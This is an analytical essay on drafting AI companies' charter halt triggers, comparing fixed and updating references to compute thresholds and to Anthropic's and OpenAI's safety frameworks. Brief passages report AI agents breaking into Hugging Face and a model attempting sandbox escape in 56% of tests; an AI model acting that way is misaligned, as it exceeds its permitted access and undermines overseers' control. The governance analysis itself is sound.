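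In 2013 new European rules replaced Core Tier 1 with a stricter measure, Common Equity Tier 1, which counted less of a bank's capital. A new British regulator also raised its requirements. The 5% conversion trigger still used the 2009 definition, so the notes would not become shares until the bank's ratio on the new measure had fallen to 1%, well below the regulator's stress test minimum of 4.5%. Lloyds passed the 2014 test with a ratio of 5%, without help from the notes, and announced that it could repay the £3.3 billion still outstanding. The trustee for the noteholders, who stood to lose years of high interest, went to court.

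The trustee first argued that the 2014 test had measured a different ratio from the one named in the contract, so the condition for early repayment could not have been met. No judge in the three courts agreed. They read "Core Tier 1" in that condition as covering whatever measure had replaced it, despite the 2009 date. Everyone had known in 2009 that the rules would change, and the Court of Appeal saw no commercial sense in limiting the clause to the old measure. Lord Neuberger, writing for the majority in the Supreme Court, doubted that this reading even departed from the literal meaning. He added that the trustee's argument might have supported early repayment, because notes can hardly be taken into account in a test that the regulator has stopped using.

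The five justices divided three to two on what "taken into account" meant. The majority held that the notes had to be able to do what Lloyds issued them to do, which was to convert into shares before the bank's capital fell to the regulator's minimum, and that they no longer could. Lord Neuberger noted that the previous paragraph used "eligible to qualify" for another kind of capital, and concluded that "taken into account" referred to what happened in practice. He also thought the condition could hardly ever be met on the trustee's reading.

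Lord Sumption, joined by Lord Clarke, thought it was enough that the regulator would still count the notes as top-tier capital if the bank's position ever got bad enough to trigger their conversion. Even under the old rules, the notes had never been certain to affect the result of a stress test. He objected that the majority's reading depended on the assumptions and pass mark the regulator chose for a particular test, and thought investors in long-dated notes could not have intended such an uncertain condition.

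The 2009 date in the Lloyds contract had different effects in two clauses, and a fixed definition in a halt trigger could be treated either way. The date did not hold in the repayment condition once the measure had disappeared, but it held in the conversion trigger, which stopped being useful as a result. Nobody asked the court to update the conversion trigger. If Larkfield's charter tied its compute definition to a date and regulators later dropped compute for some other measure, a judge might substitute the new measure. If regulators kept compute and only changed the number, the date would probably hold. Both are inferences from an English ruling that does not bind a Delaware court, and Lord Sumption thought the case raised no questions of wider legal significance.

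Lord Neuberger's approach to evidence may carry over to charters more easily. Investors trade such notes, so he relied mainly on the contract's wording and the regulator's public statements, and he warned against interpreting the contract through other documents that later buyers might not know about. He cited an older ruling that shareholders and creditors may rely on the text of a company's founding document. Under this approach, Larkfield's founders couldn't count on private emails to prove which version of a statute they had in mind.

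### One silent trigger under both readings

Suppose a fictional statute, the Model Safety Act, took effect in 2024, and section 3 defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield's charter of 1 January 2025 requires the corporation to stop training any model that becomes "a covered model as defined in section 3 of the Model Safety Act". The legislature later raises the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, effective 1 January 2027. The table shows what happens to three training runs that start after the change.

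| Planned training compute | Fixed reading: limit of 10^26 FLOP | Updating reading: limit of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Run finishes | Run finishes |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Run stops a third of the way through | Run finishes |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | Run stops after 5% of the compute | Run stops halfway |

The reference canon supports the fixed reading, because the charter cites a numbered section. Hartnett's argument and the "silent gloss" support the updating one. Under Breyer's approach, the answer would depend on why the founders chose the statute. If they thought 10^26 FLOP was dangerous in itself, the old figure should stay. If they wanted Larkfield to follow the legislature's current view of the danger, the new figure should apply. A preference for the stricter reading would not always favor the fixed one, which would be looser if the legislature had lowered the figure.

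Until a court ruled, Larkfield's directors would have to decide where to stop. Cautious directors would probably stop at 10^26 FLOP, which would satisfy both readings. Directors under commercial pressure could continue to 10^27 and would have a reasonable argument for doing so.

An updating reading also leaves open which moment counts, much as Brown did. Suppose two runs, each planned at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, begin in November 2026. The first passes 10^26 in December and has to stop on either reading. The second passes it on 10 January 2027. If the start date counts, the second run must stop too, but if the date it passes the limit counts, it may finish. Hartnett would look for the event the provision is meant to regulate, which for a halt trigger is most naturally the moment the run passes the limit. The first run would then stay halted while the second went ahead, unless the charter let the first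 restart under the new figure. In Brown, the U.S. Supreme Court objected to a similar result, in which two people who had committed the same crimes could receive very different sentences because a judge sentenced one of them two days later. A fixed reading would stop both runs at the same point.

If the legislature repealed the Model Safety Act in 2028, a fixed reference would keep the limit at 10^26 FLOP. Under Hartnett's rule for repealed laws, an updating reference would keep it at 10^27, the last figure in force. But an updating reference read literally would cover no models, so nothing could set off Larkfield's halt trigger.

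## Triggers based on training compute: a fixed figure or the regulator's current one

The Model Safety Act in the last example is invented, and its legislature changed the threshold once, on a known date. Real regulation has been less orderly. Since Larkfield's charter took effect on 1 January 2025, an American president has cancelled one compute threshold, and the European Commission has spent more than a year considering whether to change another. Developers have also learned to train more capable models with the same compute, so an unchanged threshold no longer stops the same models.

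### How fast a fixed figure ages

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that initially takes T FLOP to reach will take T/g^t FLOP after t years.

If Larkfield's founders set their limit at 10^26 FLOP because they feared what a model trained with that much compute could do, the formula shows how long the limit serves its purpose. With g = 3, training a model with the same ability four years later takes 10^26/81 FLOP, or about 1.2 × 10^24. With g = 6, it takes 10^26/1,296, or about 7.7 × 10^22, so Larkfield could build the model its founders feared with less than a thousandth of the compute its charter allows for a single run.

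Published estimates of g range from 3 to 60 (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). The table applies both ends of that range to a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

| Years since adoption | Compute needed if g = 3 | If g = 6 | If g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^18 |

The last figure in the right-hand column is hard to believe. A single AI chip running at 10^15 operations per second would perform 7.7 × 10^18 operations in a little over two hours. Barnett mentions a single consumer chip as the point at which compute limits would stop working, but gives no date for it. A rate of 60 may describe some period or some kind of task, but a drafter shouldn't project it over four years. Even the lowest estimate is a problem for a charter, because at g = 3 the compute needed falls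 to a tenth in about 25 months. At g = 6 this takes about 15 months.

Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower a training limit as efficiency improves. They would also face secret training on small, unmonitored clusters, which matters less to Larkfield because the charter binds one company that knows what it is running. The international regime that Barnett considers would restrict both large training runs and research that makes the limit less effective. But a charter that limits only compute leaves Larkfield's researchers free to work on efficiency, and each gain lets the company build a stronger model without reaching the limit. Developers often keep such gains secret, so stockholders may not be able to tell how much less effective the trigger has become.

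### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only training, but developers and users can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer, for instance by sampling many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that runs for longer. Ansari offers these numbers as a possibility and did not measure them. If they are about right, the reduction in training compute is slightly larger than four years of progress at g = 3, and a developer can have it immediately. Larkfield's compute trigger would not account for it.

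Developers can also build on compute already used to train other models. Ansari lists three methods from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a big one, has a similar effect. The new run may use very little compute while the model inherits much of the ability produced by the earlier run.

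A more capable model can take less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A charter limit set between the two amounts would have halted GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the more capable model.

The formula also doesn't measure danger. It estimates how much compute a fixed level of capability requires, but the harm a model can do also depends on who can use it, which tools it has and how well its safeguards work. Ansari reports a stronger objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable and that risk doesn't always rise with compute. Other researchers in Ansari's survey defend thresholds as practical if regulators combine them with tests of what models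 can do. Ansari similarly treats a threshold as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. If a compute figure is good only for deciding which runs to examine, the founders would need a further reason to let it stop a run by itself.

Larkfield can work out a run's total training compute before the run begins, so its directors should be able to settle quickly whether the run will pass 10^26 FLOP, at least once they have agreed on what to count.

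### When the limit catches too many models

Efficiency gains lower the compute that a given ability requires, but developers keep using more. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones.

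By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A search found no comparable count for late 2026, at 10^25 or at 10^26, but Bertuzzi's April 2026 article *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* expected tens of models to pass the EU figure in the following months. Models accumulate faster above lower thresholds. The Commission also uses a figure of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models at that scale and another 126 that might have reached it.

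Whether a figure has become too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose. Suppose Larkfield's largest run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP when the charter took effect, and its runs then grew fourfold a year, in line with the industry. A limit of 10^25 would first stop a run around the end of February 2026. If g is 3, its model would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2025. That would be too late for a founder who had feared what a 10^25 model could do, but too early for one who wanted Larkfield to stop only if it joined the handful of companies with the largest runs, because other developers had long since passed 10^25.

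They would want opposite updates, one lowering the figure and the other raising it. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to state clearly what outcome they want, because that should guide the threshold's design. The same advice applies to a charter, where a sentence stating the trigger's purpose would also help a judge decide whether the reference is fixed or updating.

The EU's purpose is closer to the second founder's. The European Commission says in a published Q&A that it may update the figure so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. A company that passes the figure takes on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop training. If Larkfield uses the figure for a halt, it will be using a threshold that officials set to decide who should do more paperwork and testing. If the reference updates, Larkfield's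 halt threshold will also move for the officials' reasons.

### What counts toward the total

Even a fixed compute limit depends on rules for which compute counts. Suppose Larkfield's charter sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic training data, 8 × 10^24 to pre-train a model on that data and on ordinary text, 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and 0.3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning for particular products. If only pre-training counts, the model stays below the limit. If everything counts, the total is 1.18 × 10^25, and Larkfield passes the limit a quarter of the way through reinforcement learning.

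Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. This includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to the Act's preamble. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a smaller or more efficient variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This rule concerns whether a model is general-purpose, so it doesn't by itself bring a distilled model over the 10^25 threshold.

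The Commission can revise its guidelines more easily than the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the consultation draft, shows that the threshold for identifying a general-purpose model rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23 in the final version. Orrick expects the Commission to keep changing the guidelines as technology develops. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

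This causes trouble for a charter that cites "the figure in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act as that article stood on 1 January 2025", because the guidelines didn't exist on that date. A director who wanted to continue a run could argue that the charter froze the law before the Commission explained how to count training compute. An opponent could answer that the guidelines only explain what the article already meant. No court has considered the point, which could decide whether a run like the one above has to stop. Copying the figure into the charter avoids the argument about dates, but the drafters then have to write the counting rule themselves.

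Larkfield's directors would probably get the running total of training compute from the managers whose project the trigger could stop. Ansari's study of hardware found no independent technical means, in the EU, the United States or Britain, of checking the compute figures that developers report. In November 2026 three civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Cloud companies record which chips a customer rents and for how many hours it uses them, and Ansari classes these records as a source that regulators could use now. A charter could require the directors to check management's total against them. That would work less well if Larkfield owned its data centres, since the records would then be its own.

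EU rules require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the compute threshold or they expect it to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this applies as early as the planning stage, because companies allocate compute for a large run in advance. Larkfield's directors could use the same forecast to identify a run that would reach the limit and refuse to approve it before it began, instead of stopping it after most of the money was spent.

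### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models that used more than 10^26 operations in training. It separately required reports on large computing clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a stated networking speed. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10^26 figure applied only until the Secretary did so.

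President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after Larkfield's charter took effect. If Larkfield's founders had copied "10^26 floating-point operations" into the charter, the revocation would not have affected the limit. If they had referred to the reporting threshold in the order "as amended from time to time", the revocation would have raised the same question as a repeal of the Model Safety Act, namely whether the charter had no limit or, under Hartnett's rule, a limit of 10^26. Hartnett wrote about legislation, so applying the rule here means extending it both to charters and to references to executive orders. A drafter can remove the doubt by naming a substitute in advance.

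A new president with a different view of AI regulation revoked the order on his first day, for reasons that had little to do with whether 10^26 was the right threshold. The Commerce Department's January 2025 export rule on advanced AI also used 10^26 operations in its controls on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the new administration abandoned it that May. A reference to an executive measure carries more political risk than a reference to a statute, because a legislature needs more votes and more time to repeal a statute.

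### The European dispute over 10^25

The EU figure remains in place. Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. As Ansari points out, there is no automatic formula. The two examples can also justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure if the aim is to catch models with a given level of ability. Cheaper computing puts more companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading companies.

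Most of the pressure has been to raise the figure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported both revising the figure and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically.

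An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). According to Bertuzzi's later article, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April, although the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier and enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models was to begin in August.

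The EU's first amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that it postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left the rules on general-purpose models on their original timetable. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still has the figure of 10^25. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, discussed recent technological developments on 18 November 2026, but Uuk's account of the meeting mentions no decision on the threshold. The board doesn't expect to meet again until March 2027, though the Commission could act without waiting for it.

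An updating reference would therefore have given Larkfield the same limit as a fixed one for almost two years. The words "as amended from time to time" keep a limit up to date only if the regulator amends its figure. The Commission did not do so in that period, although experts and governments urged it to look at the question, which was also on its own list of priorities.

### State laws and the federal gap

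California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted 10^26 operations as the threshold for a "frontier model". The definition specifies that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes to the legislature.

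The department can't change the figure itself. If a charter cited SB 53's definition as amended, a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^27 would have no effect on the company until the legislature passed a bill. The recommendation would still warn the directors, who could start preparing a charter amendment if they disliked the proposed change. An annual review is also frequent enough if the figure goes out of date slowly. At g = 3, a figure that legislators adjusted promptly each year would never be out by much more than a factor of three, but they may not adjust it every year.

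New York's RAISE Act began with a more complicated definition. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, which a FLOP threshold alone could miss. But as computing gets cheaper, a training run of just over 10^26 operations can fall below $100 million and drop out of the definition without any change to the text. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A charter that cites the act should make clear whether it means the June bill or the amended law, because "the RAISE Act of 2025" could describe either.

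Neither law existed when Larkfield adopted its charter. To use either one now, the company would have to amend the charter, even if it had included an updating reference to the EU figure or the executive order. A search found no federal statute or order since October 2026 setting a new training compute threshold. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys mentioned in Uuk's newsletter. That may make a federal figure more likely, but there is still none for a drafter to cite.

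### Larkfield's limit at each date

The table shows the limit on a single training run under four possible wordings, all adopted on 1 January 2025. This assumes that a Delaware court would accept each reference. For the updating references, that is an inference.

| Date and event | 10^26 FLOP, copied from the executive order | The order's figure, as amended | Article 51(2) as it stood on 1 January 2025 | Article 51(2) as amended |
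|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025: charter takes effect | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order | 10^26 | No limit, or 10^26 if a court keeps the last figure | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| July 2025: Commission publishes its guidelines | 10^26 | As above | 10^25, with the counting rules in dispute | 10^25, probably counted as the guidelines direct |
| 27 July 2026: EU's first amendment takes effect | 10^26 | As above | 10^25 | 10^25 |
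| Late November 2026 | 10^26 | As above | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Later, if the Commission adopts 10^26 | 10^26 | As above | 10^25 | 10^26 |

On the growth path assumed earlier, Larkfield's largest run would have reached 10^25 FLOP around the end of February 2026, and both EU wordings would have stopped it there. The copied figure of 10^26 would not stop a run until about October 2027, and the updating reference to the executive order, read literally, would never stop one.

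The EU wordings give different results in the last row. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 in 2027, a company with the fixed wording would still have to stop at 10^25, while its competitors in Europe could pass that figure without even the extra duties that now apply there. A company with the updating wording could train ten times as much, because France, Germany and others had persuaded the Commission that the old figure burdened too many firms. As with the Model Safety Act, which result suits the founders depends on why they chose the figure. If they thought a model trained at 10^25 was dangerous in itself, the new limit would be even looser than the tenfold increase suggests, because training has become more efficient since 2025.

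The Commission might also add further thresholds instead of adjusting the existing one, an option its published answers mention. If Article 51(2) came to contain both 10^25 and 10^26, with heavier duties at the higher figure, a charter that referred to "the figure in Article 51(2)" would no longer identify a single number.

A charter that refers to the EU's legal category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", instead of its compute figure would survive a change in the figure, but a model can also enter or leave that category for reasons other than compute. The Commission can designate a model below the figure on criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools. The developer of a model above the figure can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. Larkfield's managers could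 then avoid a halt by persuading officials in Brussels, who would be deciding which regulatory duties apply and might not know that a Delaware charter depended on their decision.

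## Triggers based on a safety framework's capability level: the adopted version or the current one

A capability level stops a training run because of what the model can do rather than how much compute the run uses, so gains in training efficiency don't weaken the trigger as they weaken a limit of 10^26 FLOP. But developers write these levels themselves and revise them often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023. OpenAI has issued two and was working on another in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

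### What a level contains and who can change it

A capability level combines an ability, a way of testing for it, and a rule about what the developer must do once a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

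To test for such abilities, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and decides in advance which scores suggest a model may have reached a capability level. It can then order slower checks, such as attacks by human experts. The framework doesn't list the scores, and no score is decisive on its own, because the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence. If a model does reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

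OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision.

Anthropic gives its board a larger role. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most directors through its special stock. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

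Neither company asks its stockholders to vote on changes to its framework. If each company's charter referred to its framework "as amended", Anthropic's board could change the halt trigger on its own, and a single executive could do so at OpenAI, subject to reversal. The doubts raised in Section 2 about whether Delaware law allows such a reference apply to both companies. A fixed reference would prevent later amendments from changing the trigger, but the same people would still apply the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and OpenAI's advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

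### Which revisions would have changed a charter trigger

The charter itself requires the halt, so its trigger stays the same if a revision changes only what the developer will do when a model reaches a level. If the developer redefines or deletes the level, an updating reference changes with it. The table separates these two kinds of revision and leaves out Anthropic's version 3.2, which changed only the trust's oversight powers.

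| Date | Version | Change to the levels | Change to what reaching a level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a level for AI that speeds up AI research | Ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing, no longer to stronger safeguards automatically |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a weapons level for help to state programmes and splits the AI research level in two | Adds detail on safeguards |
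| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion and splits up the autonomy category | Allows release of High-level models with sufficient safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrites the policy | Makes the pledge to pause depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research level | States that the company may still pause when the policy doesn't require it |
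| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revises the level for novel chemical and biological weapons | None |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises the AI research level again | None |

The February 2026 rewrite drew the most attention because of the pause pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), like the 2025 version, described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The current version promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, Anthropic would "strongly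 consider" pausing.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The same argument applies to a charter halt, which binds one company whatever its competitors do. But if Anthropic's charter had required it to stop at a capability level in the policy, rewriting the policy to drop the pledge would not have removed that requirement, as long as the level remained.

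Anthropic has dropped one important capability level from its framework. From March 2025, the lower of its two AI research levels, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0. The July text has no entry-level threshold. A model now reaches the AI research level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress.

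An updating reference would therefore have lost the nearer threshold just as Anthropic was finding it hard to say whether its models had crossed it. Anthropic gave a different reason for the rewrite, and had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached the level. Its motives may well have been good, but the effect on the charter would have been the same.

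The later revisions concern what "dramatically" means. Anthropic requires the rate of progress to double. In its example, compute and training efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined 9×, so doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81×. If progress without AI's help would have slowed to 3× a year and AI keeps it at 9×, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. The July version makes clear that this doesn't count, because progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly. Directors applying the April wording could have concluded that it did count.

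OpenAI's April 2025 changes show the same difference between the two kinds of revision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" labels and allowed the release of High-level models once safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. A charter that set its own halt at the High level would still have required that halt.

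In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its usage rules. The 2023 framework's Critical level for persuasion, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. OpenAI thought the harm fell outside the framework's definition of severe harm and called for remedies across society. Mowshowitz did not find this convincing. If Larkfield's charter of 1 January 2025 had required a halt at "any Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as amended from time to time", it would have stopped covering persuasion that April. A reference fixed to the text in force on 1 January would still cover it.

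### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

The cyber level gives a clearer comparison because OpenAI applied it to a real model. Suppose the certificate Delaware approved for OpenAI in October 2025 had required the company to stop training any model it determined to be at the Critical cyber level, or any later version of that model. One draft of the clause refers to the framework of 15 April 2025, and the other refers to the framework as amended.

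On 1 September 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra was at that level. Both drafts would have required a halt that day, because the framework hadn't changed. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document again before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. A search found no new version by late November. The definition OpenAI applied to Astra is nearly word for word the 2025 one.

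Whether the trigger required a determination or only a suspicion would have mattered more than which version of the framework it used. The table compares the clause with an alternative that requires a halt as soon as the company can't rule out the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Halt on a determination, under either version | Halt when the company can't rule out the level |
|---|---|---|---|
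| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra | No halt | Halt begins |
| 18 August | Announced that it would revise the framework | No halt | Halt continues |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra | Run allowed | Run forbidden |
| 1 September | Determined that Astra was at the Critical level | Halt begins, including that run | Halt continues |

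OpenAI's first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came 25 days before the company determined that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused some of its training in those weeks, but it chose what to pause and when to resume, and it restarted the large run four days before the determination. If the clause had covered only "the model" that reached the level, the company could have argued that a future version was a different model and kept the run going after 1 September as well.

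A charter that adopted OpenAI's halt requirement along with its capability level would have had little effect. The framework requires a halt only "until we have specified" adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It described what those safeguards had to prevent and published test results. When testers tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test environment, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of tests.

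A stockholder could object that results for one model are not the Critical standard that the 2025 text calls for. OpenAI would have a reasonable answer, because the framework doesn't say where the company must set out such a standard or in how much detail. Either way, the same managers would decide when the halt ended. A drafter who wants the charter to control restarting has to write those terms separately.

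The determination was also open to argument. OpenAI said Astra met the first route to the Critical level, which requires attacks on "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's published evidence covers a hardened browser, a hardened operating system and recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had said that this threshold "sounds extremely high".

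In September 2026 the label brought stricter safeguards and limited access. If it had also triggered a charter halt, managers would have had a strong reason to argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many". A fixed text would not have prevented that argument and might have encouraged it, because lawyers would then have examined every word. This is an inference about incentives, since OpenAI has never had to apply the level under such a clause.

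Suppose OpenAI had published a new framework on 25 August that redefined the Critical level as the ability to take over a defended corporate network, and that Astra had not been able to do this. The updating draft would have let training continue on 1 September, while the fixed draft would have stopped it. A stricter framework could have had the reverse effect. For example, a new level might have covered models that take unauthorised actions during testing, which OpenAI had come to see as a serious danger after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fixed draft would not have covered that danger.

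### Why developers revise their frameworks

Developers say they rewrite their frameworks because they learn that parts of them are wrong, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic's first policy specified how to test for dangerous abilities, including placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy and a sixfold safety margin between the tested models and the danger level. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the tasks without changing the policy, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Its new policy no longer fixed the tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

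If a charter had fixed the 2023 text in full, Anthropic's directors would have had to choose between running tests that their own staff thought inferior and breaching the charter. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A charter that required a halt at a certain ExploitBench score would have relied on a test whose results OpenAI doubted.

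Neither example shows that the definition of an ability has to change as often as the test. OpenAI's cyber definition names no test, so the company could replace ExploitBench without changing the definition of the level. According to Axios, most of the framework's critical thresholds date from 2023. Fixing the definition and leaving the choice of test open would have avoided the worst of these problems, although it gives whoever picks the tests considerable influence over the result.

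Definitions can still turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards when a model reached a certain level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that this level didn't call for those safeguards, and had turned it into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. Under a fixed reference to the 2023 policy, a model that reached the level would have triggered a halt that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

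The text doesn't show whether that change was a correction or a loosening, and this is the main issue in choosing between a fixed and an updating reference. The company knows most about whether a level is too strict, but it also gains most from relaxing it. Stockholders who vote on a charter amendment know less, and many of them would also profit from continued training, but a vote at least requires the directors to explain the change before it takes effect. Several of the changes in the table are neither plainly stricter nor plainly looser, which makes one-way update rules hard to apply.

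Some older terms also lose their meaning. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" originally described both models and the safeguards for them. In version 2.0 they described only safeguards, and since version 3.0 Anthropic has used them for safeguards on its existing models, not to set requirements for future ones. If Larkfield's charter required a halt when a model "reaches ASL-4, as defined in Anthropic's policy as amended", it would now refer to a definition that Anthropic no longer maintains. The 2023 text might not help the directors either, because in it Anthropic committed to define the evaluations for each level only by the time it developed models at the level below, and it dropped that commitment in March 2025.

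Capability definitions stay useful longer if they compare models with a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons is defined by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's level for novel weapons compares a model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. If the baseline were current tools, each new model would add less to what people could already do, and a dangerous model might never reach the level. A drafter who copies such a definition should copy its baseline too.

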